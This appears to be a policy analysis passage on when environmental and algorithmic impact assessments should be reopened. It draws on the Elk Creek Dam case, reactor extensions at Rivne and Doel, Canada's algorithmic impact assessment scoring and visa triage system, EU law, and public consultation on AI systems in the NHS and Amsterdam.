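A scope can be reasonable when an authority approves a project and become wrong later. The company may change the activity, new evidence of harm may appear, or the activity may continue longer than the assessment covered. All three can happen with an old nuclear reactor. A reactor's planned lifetime is an essential parameter in its safety analysis, according to Joint Project's *Non-Paper* (2023), a briefing from a network of groups critical of nuclear power. To run the reactor longer, the operator often has to replace major equipment, while the remaining parts keep ageing. Mraz (2022), in *Nuclear Power Plants Lifetime Extension*, put the number of European reactors older than 30 years at about 120.

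The simplest way to catch such changes is a fixed review date. World Nuclear News' *EU court rules on extended operation of Doel units* reported that the operator of Doel 1 and 2, two Belgian reactors near Antwerp, had to submit the results of their fourth ten-yearly safety review before running them past 40 years. A fixed date ensures a review is due even if nobody has noticed a problem. But a problem that appears in the second year of a ten-year cycle may not be reviewed for another eight, and a safety review need not cover other parts of an environmental assessment, such as the alternatives to the reactor.

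A rule can instead name an event that requires a new study, such as a design change or a significant finding. This can work faster, but the body that approved the project usually decides whether the event has happened. A complaint procedure lets outsiders raise the question when the operator and the regulator see no reason to.

### The US test for a supplementary statement

The leading US case on new evidence concerns the Elk Creek Dam in Oregon. The Army Corps of Engineers finished an EIS for the dam in 1971 and a supplement in 1980, which predicted no major effect on fish production. In February 1985, two biologists at the state wildlife department wrote an internal memo suggesting that the dam would harm salmon. That October, four organisations, including two associations of river guides, sued to stop construction. They wanted a second supplement that addressed the memo and 1982 federal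 soil maps.

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989), the justices held that an agency must write a supplementary EIS if two conditions hold:

1. Some major federal action still lies ahead.
2. The new information is sufficient to show that this remaining action will affect the environment significantly, in a way or to an extent that the agency has not already considered.

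The justices reasoned that Congress wanted to stop agencies from acting on incomplete information, and that an agency should not ignore new information just because it has approved a project. But they held that an agency need not write a supplement for every new fact, because it would then never finish its work.

The first condition leaves a large gap because harm can appear after the agency has made its last decision. Suppose the federal land agency approves the invented quarry beside Mill Lane and has nothing left to decide. If the residents' wells fail three years later, their evidence will be far better than it was during scoping, but the agency will owe them no supplement unless the company needs another major federal decision, perhaps to dig deeper.

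The second condition gives the agency a lot of discretion. The organisations argued that the meaning of "significant" was a legal question, which judges should answer for themselves. The justices unanimously disagreed. They said the memo's accuracy and its effect on the earlier findings were technical questions, so a court should overturn the Corps's decision only if it was "arbitrary and capricious". An agency may rely on the reasonable opinions of its own experts even if the judges find the other side's experts more persuasive.

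The Corps had examined the memo closely. The biologists estimated that warming the river by one degree Celsius in January would cut the survival of young spring chinook salmon by 60 to 80 per cent. Scientists at their own department later lowered this to between 30 and 40 per cent. The Corps calculated that the dam would usually leave the river no warmer, and would never warm it by more than 0.6 degrees. It also hired two outside experts, who criticised the study behind the memo. It was less careful with the soil maps, which its report did not specifically discuss. Because the Corps had done detailed studies in the 1970s, the justices still accepted its general conclusion that the water would be no muddier than predicted.

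The timing of the evidence also counted against the challengers. Nobody had given the Corps the memo before the lawsuit, and the justices took this as a sign that the two employees who wrote it were not very worried. That inference seems rather harsh, because their department was officially neutral about the dam. Challengers are safer sending new evidence to the agency as soon as it exists, with a dated request for a supplement.

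An agency can still lose in court if it refuses to evaluate new evidence. The justices had little doubt that the Corps would have needed a supplement if everything in the memo and the maps had been new and accurate. They also told courts not to accept an agency's wish for finality without checking that it had evaluated the evidence. The Corps issued its written evaluation in January 1986, three months after the organisations sued, so the lawsuit may have got them a reasoned answer, though not a supplement.

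The justices cited rules that the Council on Environmental Quality has since withdrawn. But they used the rules only to support their reading of the statute, so the duty probably survives. It may be harder to enforce now, because the Supreme Court told judges in its 2025 ruling on the Utah railway to defer even more to agencies' choices about what to study.

### The Rivne reactors in Ukraine

The Oregon groups had to present new information about the dam. Environmental groups in Ukraine and Belgium argued instead that extending a reactor's life is itself an activity that needs an assessment, even without new evidence of danger.

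In 2010, Ukraine extended the lives of two reactors at Rivne without an environmental impact assessment and without informing the neighbouring states that an accident might affect, according to *Letter to EBRD* (2013) by Bankwatch, a campaign group that monitors public lending. The Espoo Convention, a 1991 treaty, requires governments to assess certain proposed activities that could do significant harm across a border, and to consult the countries at risk. It was unclear whether extending a reactor's life counted as a proposed activity.

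Ecoclub, a Ukrainian environmental group, took the matter to the treaty's compliance committee in 2011, as Ecoclub Rivne's *Operation of old nuclear units according to the new rules* recounts. A government can formally bring a case against another, as Romania once did against Ukraine, according to records of UNECE, the UN body that hosts the treaty. A private group can only send information and hope the committee opens a case on its own initiative. The committee did so in this case, and in March 2013 it concluded that Ukraine had broken the treaty.

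Seman (2016) reports in *New cases at UN and EU bodies against Ukraine's prolongation of nuclear* that the committee also wanted the same rule to apply to other lifetime extensions. That was a much bigger gain than an assessment of two reactors, and governments spent years negotiating over it. In 2017 they set up a working group led by the UK and Germany to draft guidance, according to the Ecologic Institute, which advised the German side. By 2020, Mraz notes, complaints were open about 55 reactors at 16 sites. Governments adopted the guidance that December, and the Council of the European Union described it as "the most sensitive item on the agenda" of the meeting.

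The guidance describes situations that amount to a lifetime extension, and *Life Time Extension of Nuclear Power Plants* (Giersch, 2022) sets these out alongside the engineering. The descriptions are useful because some reactors have licences with no end date, so their operators can run them past the planned lifetime through a series of repairs and safety reviews, without anyone making a decision called an extension. Governments can still disagree about how widely the guidance applies, and Joint Project wrote its briefing to argue for a broad reading.

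Progress at Rivne was slow. Ukraine began the cross-border assessment in 2017, and it was still under way in 2021, when Austria's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, published an expert review of it, *Rivne 1&2 Lifetime Extension*. All four reactors at the site were operating at the time. The Espoo Convention Implementation Committee was still following up the case in 2023. Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 can explain only the later part of the delay. The complaint clearly led to an assessment that Ukraine had not planned, but it is less clear whether the assessment changed anything at the plant.

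A right to complain directly does not guarantee a quick answer either. In May 2014, Greenpeace's Dutch branch filed its own complaint about the extension of the Borssele reactor in the Netherlands under the Aarhus Convention, a separate treaty on public participation. The report of the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee (2019) came out more than four and a half years later.

### Doel 1 and 2 in Belgium

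Belgium decided in 2003 to close each of its seven reactors after 40 years of operation. Doel 1 stopped producing electricity in February 2015. In June, parliament passed a law that let it restart and gave both Doel 1 and Doel 2 about ten more years. That November, the government and the operator, Electrabel, agreed on €700 million of works to modernise the two reactors, although nobody had carried out an environmental impact assessment.

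In January 2016, two Belgian environmental associations asked the country's Constitutional Court to annul the law. They could go straight to a court, which Ecoclub could not do under the Espoo Convention. The Constitutional Court sent eight questions to the EU's highest court in June 2017 and got its answers two years later.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Belgian law extending the operating life of nuclear power stations* (2019) summarises the reasoning. Under the EU directive on environmental assessment, a project normally involves physical change to a site. The law of June 2015 changed only dates, but parliament must have known that the reactors could not run for another decade without major works. The judges therefore treated the extension and the works as one project, subject to the Belgian court's findings of fact. They considered its environmental risks comparable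 in scale to those of first starting the reactors, so an environmental impact assessment was compulsory. Because Doel is near the Dutch border, Belgium also had to consult the Netherlands. Both the assessment and the consultation should have taken place before parliament voted.

Belgium therefore could not avoid an assessment by splitting the project into a law and a contract. The reasoning is less helpful against an extension that needs no significant works, because the works made this extension a project.

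The judges also allowed Belgium to do the assessment late, on two conditions. National rules must not let anyone use late assessment to get around the law, and the assessment must cover the effects that have already occurred as well as those still to come. Without the second condition, Belgium could benefit from the delay by assessing only the remaining years.

In *Inter-Environnement Wallonie en Bond Beter Leefmilieu Vlaanderen*, the Belgian Constitutional Court annulled the law on March 5, 2020, but kept it in effect until December 31, 2022 at the latest. The EU court had allowed this only if an immediate shutdown would create a genuine and serious threat to the electricity supply that the country could not address in any other way. The Belgian judges found that imports could not fill the gap, partly because neighbouring countries were closing power stations too. Cenevska, a legal scholar,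 criticises the EU court for giving national authorities no guidance on how to recognise such a threat, which could lead to arbitrary decisions.

Belgium then published an EIA and held a cross-border consultation from April to June 2021. It drew 9,552 responses, according to *Case C-411/17, Inter-Environnement Wallonie and Bond Beter Leefmilieu Vlaanderen*, a presentation by Constitutional Court president Lavrysen. When the consultation closed, Doel 1 had less than four years left to run. Parliament passed a new law confirming the extension, according to *Parliament approves Doel 1 and 2 extension* in The Brussels Times.

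The reactors kept running throughout. Doel 1 closed on February 14, 2025, according to Electrabel's *Final shutdown of Doel 1* (2025). Doel 2 closed on November 30, according to Enerdata's *Belgium permanently shuts down its 445 MW Doel 2 nuclear reactor* (2025). Both dates are within a day of those in the annulled law. The associations won an assessment and a public consultation, but neither shortened the extension.

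They may have had more influence on the next assessment. For the extension of two other reactors, Doel 4 and Tihange 3, the Belgian economy ministry, FPS Economy, presents an environmental impact assessment made in accordance with the 2020 judgment.

### Designing a trigger

These cases suggest that people other than operators and regulators should be able to start a review. In the Oregon case and at Rivne, outsiders raised matters that the responsible authority had not taken up. But letting outsiders ask for a review is of limited use if the authority can answer whenever it likes. A deadline of a few weeks for deciding whether to reopen the scope would be realistic, because that decision takes much less work than the new study.

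It also matters who decides whether more assessment is needed. According to FPS Economy, Belgium's nuclear regulator confirmed in June 2025 that the works at Tihange 3 needed no additional EIA. This may well be correct, since the extension already had one, but an outsider who disagrees needs published reasons and someone else to appeal to.

The evidence required to reopen a scope should depend on the reason for reopening it. If the operator wants to extend or substantially change the activity, that should be enough, as it was at Doel. If outsiders claim a new harm, they should have to give a plausible reason to think the old findings are wrong, but should not have to prove the harm before anyone studies it. Operators usually hold the monitoring data, so a high standard of proof would mainly protect operators who keep their data private.

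The hardest choice is whether to stop the activity during a review. Opponents can use weak claims to cause expensive delays if it always stops, but the operator loses little by delaying if it never does. By the time the Supreme Court ruled on the Elk Creek Dam, the Corps had built about a third of it. A reasonable compromise is to pause whatever would be hard to undo and let the rest continue under temporary protections. A final date, like the one the Belgian court set, puts pressure on the authorities to finish.

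Allowing people to reopen a scope risks repeated claims. In *Marsh*, the U.S. Supreme Court quoted an older warning that no decision would ever be final if each new fact entitled litigants to a rehearing. A repeat claim should therefore have to include evidence or a change of circumstances that the authority has not already considered. The authority should consider small findings together, because a slow decline in groundwater may not look significant in any single month.

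For Mill Lane, a condition in the quarry's permit might combine these rules:

> The agency will reopen the groundwater study if any monitored well falls more than five feet below its predicted level, or if the company asks to dig below 70 feet or to extend the quarry's life. Any household may also request a review by sending evidence that the study did not consider. The agency will decide within 30 days and give reasons. The company will not deepen the pit, and will supply water to any house whose well has failed, until the agency refuses the request or completes the new study. If the new study takes more than a year, the permission to pump will lapse unless an independent reviewer extends it. The company will publish its well readings every month. The agency may reject a repeat request that contains nothing new.

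With the five-foot limit, the residents don't have to argue about what is significant, the issue on which the Oregon groups lost. But the limit covers only a harm that somebody foresaw. If the pumping instead drew polluted water into the wells, the water levels might look normal, and the households would need their own right to request a review.

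## What outsiders can change in an algorithmic impact assessment

In April 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research centre then based at New York University, proposed that public agencies assess automated systems much as they assess roads and dams. Before buying a system, an agency would tell the public about it, publish its own assessment of the effects on different communities, and give outside researchers access. The public could then comment, and people who thought the assessment inadequate could challenge it.

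Governments that later adopted algorithmic impact assessments (AIAs) kept self-assessment and some public disclosure, but mostly left out public comment and challenges. Canada is a useful example because its federal government has required AIAs since 2020 and publishes the questions, scoring and completed forms. A Canadian AIA is a questionnaire, so the people who write the questions set most of its scope before anyone fills it in. An outsider can try to change the answers in one assessment or the questions in all of them.

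### How the Canadian questionnaire works

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which sets management rules for federal departments, runs the scheme under a directive on automated decision-making. The directive applies when a department uses a system to make an administrative decision or to help an official make one. An administrative decision is one that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as a decision about a visa, a benefit or a public service job.

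The department that wants to use the system fills in the form. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, last modified in May 2026, gives these maximum scores:

| Part of the form | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** |
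| Consultation | 4 | 10 |
| Other mitigation | 37 | 67 |
| **All mitigation questions** | **41** | **77** |

The calculation has four steps:

1. Add up the risk points. The total is the raw impact score.
2. Add up the mitigation points.
3. If the department has at least 80 per cent of the mitigation points, take 15 per cent off the raw score. Otherwise leave it alone.
4. Divide the result by 169. A score of up to 25 per cent is Level I (little or no impact), up to 50 per cent is Level II (moderate), up to 75 per cent is Level III (high), and anything above that is Level IV (very high).

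The level determines which safeguards the department must adopt. Departments should complete the form when design begins and again before the system goes into use, and publish the second version.

A fixed list of questions has an advantage over the scoping decisions that caused the first Trans Mountain assessment to fail, because a department can't quietly drop the section on privacy and anyone can compare its answers with another department's. But a harm that fits none of the questions doesn't raise the score, however serious it is.

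Under the scoring instructions, a department that doesn't know the answer to a question should select the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But the same rule can understate risk, because a department that never looked for a harm may score lower than one that looked and found it. Outsiders can sometimes raise the score by supplying evidence that answers a question the department couldn't.

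### How a department can skip consultation

Consultation is worth 10 of the 77 mitigation points. A department that earns none of those 10 but all the others has 67 points, or 87 per cent, and still gets the reduction. The threshold is just under 62 points, so the department could lose another five and still qualify.

Suppose a system's raw impact score is 90. That is 53 per cent of the maximum and puts the system at Level III. The reduction lowers the score to 76.5, or 45 per cent, and the system drops to Level II. Any raw score between roughly 86 and 99 leads to the same drop.

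The drop matters to the people affected by the decisions. Under the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a human had to make the final decision at Level III, the department's most senior official had to approve the system, and the department had to publish a plain-language description of it. None of these requirements applied at Level II, so a machine could make the decision alone. A department that consulted nobody could therefore still, because of its other safeguards, run a fairly risky system without a human decision-maker.

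The four consultation questions carry an average of 2.5 points each, against about 1.8 for the other questions in the mitigation section. An audit trail or a bias test may also protect people more directly than a meeting would. But those safeguards address harms the department has already thought of, and better logs can't make up for failing to ask people. A simple fix would be to make consulting affected people a condition of the 15 per cent reduction, whatever the total mitigation score.

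### Whether departments must consult affected people

The questions on consultation have moved towards the people affected. *The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, an early description of the tool, includes a question about whether the department has consulted everyone it needs to, "e.g. legal, HR, IT". A later version, also published by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, lists privacy and legal advisers, digital policy teams and subject experts in other sectors. But neither list includes the people whose applications the system would handle.

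The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) includes questions on whether the department consulted the clients "most impacted" by the system and whether it consulted clients or communities that the system will affect adversely. A department can answer "no" or "unsure" to either, as long as it explains why.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making probably does not require departments to consult the people affected. The 2023 version told departments to consult qualified experts and their own lawyers, but not those people. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed new requirements to record clients' complaints and to make recourse timely and easy to reach, but no requirement to consult clients. The government amended the directive in June 2025.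 The form prepared for that amendment allows departments to answer "no" on consultation, which it probably would not if consultation had become compulsory.

An obligation to explain is still useful, because a published excuse can embarrass a department. But affected people would need the department to be required to answer what they have told it, and it only has to say why it didn't ask them.

### Where an outsider's concern fits on the form

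Four questions in the 2025 text give outsiders some purchase.

- Question 2.11 is whether the department considered doing the job without automation. If it did, it must say why it preferred automation.
- Question 3.6 is whether clients, their representatives, the media, auditors or parliamentary committees have raised harms with the existing service. The department must name the harm and the group that raised it, and explain what it did about it.
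- Question 8.18 is whether some clients will suffer the most significant negative impacts. The department must give a description whether it answers yes or no.
- Question 10.5 is whether the people consulted raised significant concerns about matters such as fairness, surveillance or barriers to access, and how the department handled them.

Question 3.6 comes closest to a duty to respond, and people can use it without being invited. But it covers harms from the *existing* way of delivering the service, so a concern about a system that is not yet running may not count. Question 10.5 covers such concerns, but only from people the department chose to consult. If someone who was not consulted objects to a new system, the form has no obvious place for their objection.

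She can improve her chances by describing an existing problem with the service that the new system might make worse, and by putting it on record with a body that counts under question 3.6. A paragraph in an auditor's report is harder to leave off the form than a letter. Once the system has run for a while, it presumably becomes part of the existing service, so her original objection should fit at the next review.

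Timing is a bigger problem, because the department completes its first version early, while it can still change the design, but the version it must publish is completed just before launch. Outsiders will often first see the scope when the system is already built, like the European residents who first see the scope of an environmental assessment in the finished report. The department must then review the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. It picks the schedule, though the Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for systems at Levels III and IV. The instructions give outsiders no way to start a review.

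Expert review helps less than it could. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, every system at Levels II to IV must undergo it, but the department selects the reviewers. The 2023 directive allowed a contractor with relevant expertise to be the reviewer and required review only of the system. The 2024 proposals would have extended review to the impact assessment, which would at least give an independent person a chance to notice a harm it left out.

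Only part of AI Now's route of challenge remains. Departments must tell people how to contest decisions made about them, so a visa applicant can challenge her refusal but not the assessment of the system behind it. To challenge the assessment, she would have to go to court, where judges can be receptive. In 2020, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales found a police force's data protection assessment of facial recognition deficient after Ed Bridges sued.

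### The visa triage system

Canada's immigration department uses one of these systems to sort temporary visa applications from overseas. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared the department's published assessment with what applicants wrote online.

The system sorts applications into tiers by complexity and automatically finds some applicants eligible. An officer still checks whether those applicants are admissible to Canada and makes the final decision. The system can't refuse anyone, and officers don't see the rules it applied.

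The assessment puts the system at Level II and rates its effect on individuals' rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", mainly because the system only sorts applications and its automatic decisions are all favourable. This is a reasonable argument about refusals, but if waiting also counts as a harm, the system may matter a good deal to people whose files it doesn't select for quick treatment.

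Applicants wrote a lot about waiting. One person had watched the official processing time rise from about 210 days to over 390. Another had a job offer that would not stay open. A pregnant woman wanted her parents with her when she gave birth in November. They had already been refused once, and she feared a second refusal would count against them later. People also tried to work out whether nationality or an existing US visa made a difference. According to Das and colleagues, the assessment refers to testing for gender bias but does not substantially address nationality or financial means.

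The department had consulted outsiders, including academics, immigration lawyers and the Office of the Privacy Commissioner. Immigration lawyers know a great deal about delay, so they can partly stand in for applicants, but they mostly meet people who can afford a lawyer. A privacy regulator would naturally focus on personal data.

The form may be part of the problem. Das and colleagues found that only nine of the 65 risk questions invite a long written answer. No question in the 2025 text is directly about delay. A department could describe delay under well-being, economic interests or the groups worst affected, but one that thinks of it as a staffing problem could answer every question honestly and never mention it.

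The expert review did not fill the gap either. The National Research Council, a federal research body, mainly examined the modelling. It praised the documentation and the use of a decision tree, a chain of simple yes-or-no rules that people can follow, and suggested trying more complex models. The department kept the tree because it was easier to explain. The review was useful, but a reviewer can confirm that a model sorts files accurately without examining what happens to the people whose files are processed more slowly.

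The study's evidence about applicants is thin. The researchers collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums, from June 2021 to September 2025. Only about 5 per cent, or roughly 160 posts, fell into the groups they linked to temporary visas. They say the posts don't represent public opinion. People whose visas arrived on time have little reason to post, and the researchers could not retrieve deleted material.

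Nobody has shown that triage causes the delays here. Applications may have risen, or the department may have had too few officers. Das and colleagues may be right that the system speeds up simple cases and offers little to complicated ones. But it could also shorten everyone's wait by taking simple files off officers' desks and leaving them more time for the rest. The posts don't show which of these is happening, but they do show that delay matters enough to applicants to belong in the assessment.

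The department presumably has the records that would settle it. An applicants' group could write something like this:

> Please add the effect of triage on waiting times to the assessment. For each tier and each visa office, give the median wait and the wait of the slowest tenth of applicants, for the year before the system started and every year since. Under question 8.18, please consider people who are travelling for a birth, a funeral or a job with a fixed start date. Please also report whether triage puts applicants of some nationalities in the slower tiers more often than others with similar files. If you decide that delay is outside the assessment, please say so in the published version and explain why.

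The before-and-after figures would not be conclusive, because other things changed over the same years. Comparing similar files just above and just below the line between two tiers would give better evidence, though an outsider may need a statistician's help to ask for this. The study doesn't follow any request like this one, so it doesn't show how the department would respond.

### Who decides which systems need an assessment

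All of this applies only if an assessment exists. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets five conditions, and a system that fails any of them does not need an assessment.

1. A department covered by the directive uses the system. That means about 97 institutions. The Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes, is not one of them.
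2. The department developed or bought the system after April 1, 2020, or has significantly modified it since.
3. The system contributes to an administrative decision.
4. The system replaces or assists human judgement. Checking that an applicant is over 18 doesn't count if the law sets that limit.
5. The system is in real use. Tests on sample data are exempt, but a pilot that affects actual clients is not.

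National security systems are also outside the directive, although the Secretariat encourages departments to follow as much of it as they safely can.

These conditions cover more than artificial intelligence, and they apply even when an official makes the final decision. But the department decides whether its own systems meet them, and that judgment can be hard to check. For example, an older immigration tool called Chinook has condensed visa files into simplified views for officers since 2018. Lawyers complained that officers were relying on the summaries and sending out generic refusals. The department replied that Chinook is a tool based on Microsoft Excel, not AI, and that it makes no decisions.

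Neither point would exempt Chinook, because the guide's examples of systems in scope include one that summarises client information for officers determining eligibility. But Chinook might be exempt because it predates April 2020. An outsider would have to show that the department has significantly modified it since then, and the department holds the records of any changes.

A department that can't comply with the directive may ask an internal government board for an exception. The guide describes no similar process for a member of the public who thinks a department has wrongly left a system out.

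In November 2025 the government published its first register of federal AI systems, with about 400 entries. People can compare it with the published assessments and ask about any system that has none. A missing assessment doesn't prove a breach, because the system may be a spam filter or an experiment, or may be older than the directive. But people can ask the department which of the five conditions it relies on. The register is less useful for simple rule-based tools, which the directive covers but a list of AI systems might omit.

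The directive itself can change, because the Secretariat has to review it every two years. Outsiders probably have the most influence here, since a new question or a wider directive affects every later assessment, while a successful request about one assessment affects only one system. Similarly, Ecoclub's complaint about two Ukrainian reactors led to guidance for the whole Espoo Convention.

The third review produced the clearest extension of scope. Since April 2023, the directive has covered the government's internal services, including hiring, performance management and security screening, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023). Before then, a civil servant whom an automated system had screened out of a promotion had no assessment to read. The review also added questions on people with disabilities and required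 departments to publish each assessment before launch.

By the four-question test, this matter was clearly outside the old scope, but it is less certain that civil servants got it included themselves. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Progress on AI in government* says that officials consulted more than 30 groups in 2022, among them unions and networks of employees from disadvantaged groups. However, the report that officials had written for those consultations, the Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, already contained recommendations on scope. The unions may have asked for the extension of scope or merely welcomed it.

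The fourth review had more mixed results. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that the directive cover seven independent offices it excluded, such as the Auditor General's. It also included a draft list of unacceptable uses, including emotion recognition, and several draft questions for the form. The Secretariat's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making* announced that people could respond to a survey until January 8, 2025.

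One proposed question asked whether the system's effectiveness in meeting clients' needs would exceed its potential impacts. This question would have made departments weigh the benefits against the harms in public. It isn't in the following spring's text, for reasons that are unclear. The final form does have more room for written explanations, which may help with the kind of omission that Das and colleagues found.

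Some requests went well beyond changes to the form. In *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025), AIGS Canada, a group concerned with advanced AI, asked for mandatory safety cases and safeguards comparable to those in nuclear power and aviation. The Secretariat's summary of the June 2025 changes mentions more detailed questions, clearer responsibility for senior officials and better testing, but not safety cases.

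Officials at the Secretariat call the tool a work in progress, according to the World Privacy Forum (2024), which is encouraging for anyone who wants to propose a missing question. But officials can also remove questions, so a group that gets one added should check that it is still there after the next review.

### What EU law requires

The European Union has two relevant assessments, and neither gives the public a general right to comment.

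Article 27 of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires some organisations to assess how a high-risk AI system will affect fundamental rights before they first use it. It applies to public bodies, to private companies that provide public services, and to firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The assessment must describe how and for how long the organisation will use the system, who is likely to be affected, and what specific harms they face. It must also describe how humans will oversee the system and what will happen if things go wrong, including how people can complain.

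The organisation has to name the groups at risk but doesn't have to consult them. Recital 96, in the Act's preamble, adds only that organisations "could involve" representatives of those groups, independent experts and civil society, and a recital helps courts to interpret a law but does not create a duty. The organisation may also rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the company that supplied the system, so anything missing from the supplier's scope can also be missing from its own.

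Article 27 does not yet apply in practice, because an amending law of July 2026 postponed the duties for this class of high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, is somewhat stronger on consultation. An organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment if its use of personal data is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. Under Article 35(9), the organisation "shall seek the views" of those people or their representatives "where appropriate". It need not do so if that would harm commercial or public interests, or security.

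"Where appropriate" gives organisations a lot of discretion, and a company that wants to keep a product secret can use the exception for commercial interests. European data protection authorities narrowed this discretion a little in 2017, when they issued guidance telling organisations to record their reasons if they don't ask for people's views, or if they ask and then go against them. But the regulation doesn't require anyone to publish the assessment, so outsiders may never see those reasons.

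| | AI Now's proposal | Canada | EU AI Act, Article 27 | EU data protection, Article 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting affected people | Public comment period | "No" accepted with an explanation | Optional | Required "where appropriate" |
| Publication | Before the agency buys the system | Before launch | Public bodies register a summary, with exceptions | Not required |
| Outside review | Independent researchers | Experts whom the department selects, at Levels II to IV | Regulator receives the results | Regulator, if the risk stays high |
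| Challenging the assessment | Yes | No route in the directive | Complaint to the regulator | Complaint to the regulator |

The main advantage Europeans have over Canadians is the right to complain to a regulator. A complaint works best against an organisation that has done no assessment or has left out something the law lists. It is weaker against one that has covered every heading, but badly, for the same reason that courts usually defer to an agency that has addressed a matter in some way.

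Suppose a European city plans to use software to pick out welfare claims for investigation. Until December 2027, a claimants' group would do better to rely on the data protection rules. It could write to the city's data protection officer, whom every public authority must have, and ask whether the city has sought claimants' views. It should name the harm it wants in the assessment, such as payments stopping during an investigation, and ask for the recorded reason if the city leaves it out. If the city doesn't release the assessment, the group could try a request under the freedom of information laws that many European countries have.

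## Workshops, advisory councils and surveys on AI risk

Few laws require an organisation to consult the people its AI system will affect. Some organisations and researchers consult them anyway, through workshops, standing councils and surveys. These can reach people who would never find the relevant question on a government form. But when consultation is voluntary, the organiser decides what it covers and what to do with the answers.

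### What participants can change

Suppose the city that wants software to pick out welfare claims for investigation invites claimants to discuss the plan. What they can achieve depends on what the city asks them about.

- The list of harms. The city asks what could go wrong, and a claimant points out that payments often stop during an investigation.
- The ranking of harms. The city shows claimants a list and asks which items matter most. They can move stopped payments to the top if the list includes them.
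- The design. The city asks which data the software should use, or who should check its results.
- The use. The city asks whether it should have the software at all.

Adding a harm to the list widens the assessment once somebody studies that harm. Asking whether to use the software can also widen it, because this introduces the option of not using it. A design change may leave the assessment's scope unchanged, and a ranking can narrow it if the city drops the lowest-ranked items. Participants sometimes go beyond the question they are asked, as the Great Whale panels found.

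The organiser also has to decide whom to recruit. People who have been through a welfare investigation know how the agency behaves, while a cross-section of the public better indicates what voters will accept. Participants also need information about the system, and if it all comes from the developer, they hear only the developer's side.

The organiser can combine participants' views in several ways. A council can deliberate and issue one opinion. A survey usually averages responses, which can hide an even split or a small group that would suffer badly. A workshop can list every idea, though the list may not show how many people agree with each. It also matters a great deal whether the person who receives the result can act on it.

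### Patient workshops for health data projects

The NHS AI Lab, part of England's health service, planned a national collection of medical images that companies and researchers could apply to use. It worked with the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, on an algorithmic impact assessment for the applicants. Ada Lovelace Institute's *Algorithmic impact assessment* (2022) proposes these steps:

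1. The applicant's team spends three to five hours on a template. It describes the best and worst outcomes, who might be harmed, and how the team would reduce the harm.
2. The committee that controls access to the data rejects careless or incomplete applications.
3. Eight to twelve patients and members of the public discuss the team's answers at a workshop, and may add harms.
4. The team revises the template.
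5. The committee reads the new version alongside a separate account of the workshop, and decides whether to release the data.
6. The Lab publishes the assessment, and the team returns to it after major changes.

The participants would come from a paid panel of 25 to 30 people, drawn from groups that such exercises usually underrepresent. They would attend an introductory session on AI in healthcare. Two independent experts would join each workshop, so the developer would not be the only source of technical information.

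The separate account in step 5 is the best part of the design. An NHS note-taker writes it and the panellists check it. If it differs significantly from the applicant's version, the committee can demand more work or refuse access to the data. The Institute first wanted applicants to run their own workshops. It changed its mind partly because many lacked the resources, and partly because they might play down the panellists' concerns, which it calls "participation washing".

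The plan is weaker on independence. The Institute thought the organiser should be independent of both the NHS and the applicants, but gave the job to the NHS AI Lab. The Lab would also have two of the at least 11 seats on the committee. Patients would have the same number of ordinary members representing them, although the deputy chair would come from a patients' rights or civil society organisation.

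The panellists could not block a project themselves, and the Institute acknowledges that their discussion might not change the design. It says the panellists would ideally meet again before launch to judge whether anyone should use the system.

The Lab worried about the number of applications and suggested holding workshops for only some of them. The Institute replied that choosing the risky-looking ones would favour harms that existing procedures already cover. This is a good argument against many kinds of screening, because a harm that nobody has thought of can't make an application look risky. The Institute recommended a workshop for every application at first, in quarterly batches, and thought the Lab might be able to choose among applications once it had some experience.

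The NHS did begin a trial in spring 2022, according to Ipsos' *NHS AI Lab Dialogue* (2022), a slide deck from that October. NHS's *Governing the use of data for AI* describes the trial as part of the process for gaining access to data collections such as the national database of Covid-19 chest images. Neither gives results, so they don't establish whether patients changed any project. Results would be unusually informative, because comparing each template before and after its workshop would show which harms the patients had added.

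### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam actually built software like the city's in the example above. It began designing Smart Check in 2019 to help decide which welfare applications needed investigation. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing, but they could delay money that applicants needed. The city reasonably hoped to investigate fewer people and find more of the applications with errors.

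In late 2021 the developers presented the plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 people that included welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups. They explained the model's purpose, its data and variables, and their bias analysis. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by three news organisations, reports that the members remained unconvinced after two more meetings. In March 2022 the Council formally advised the city to stop.

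According to Openresearch.amsterdam, which carries the city's account, the Council objected to variables such as year of birth, because treating age as a sign of possible fraud was discriminatory. It also objected that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control. Its broadest argument was that a fraud rate of only about 3 per cent of applications could not justify processing so much personal data.

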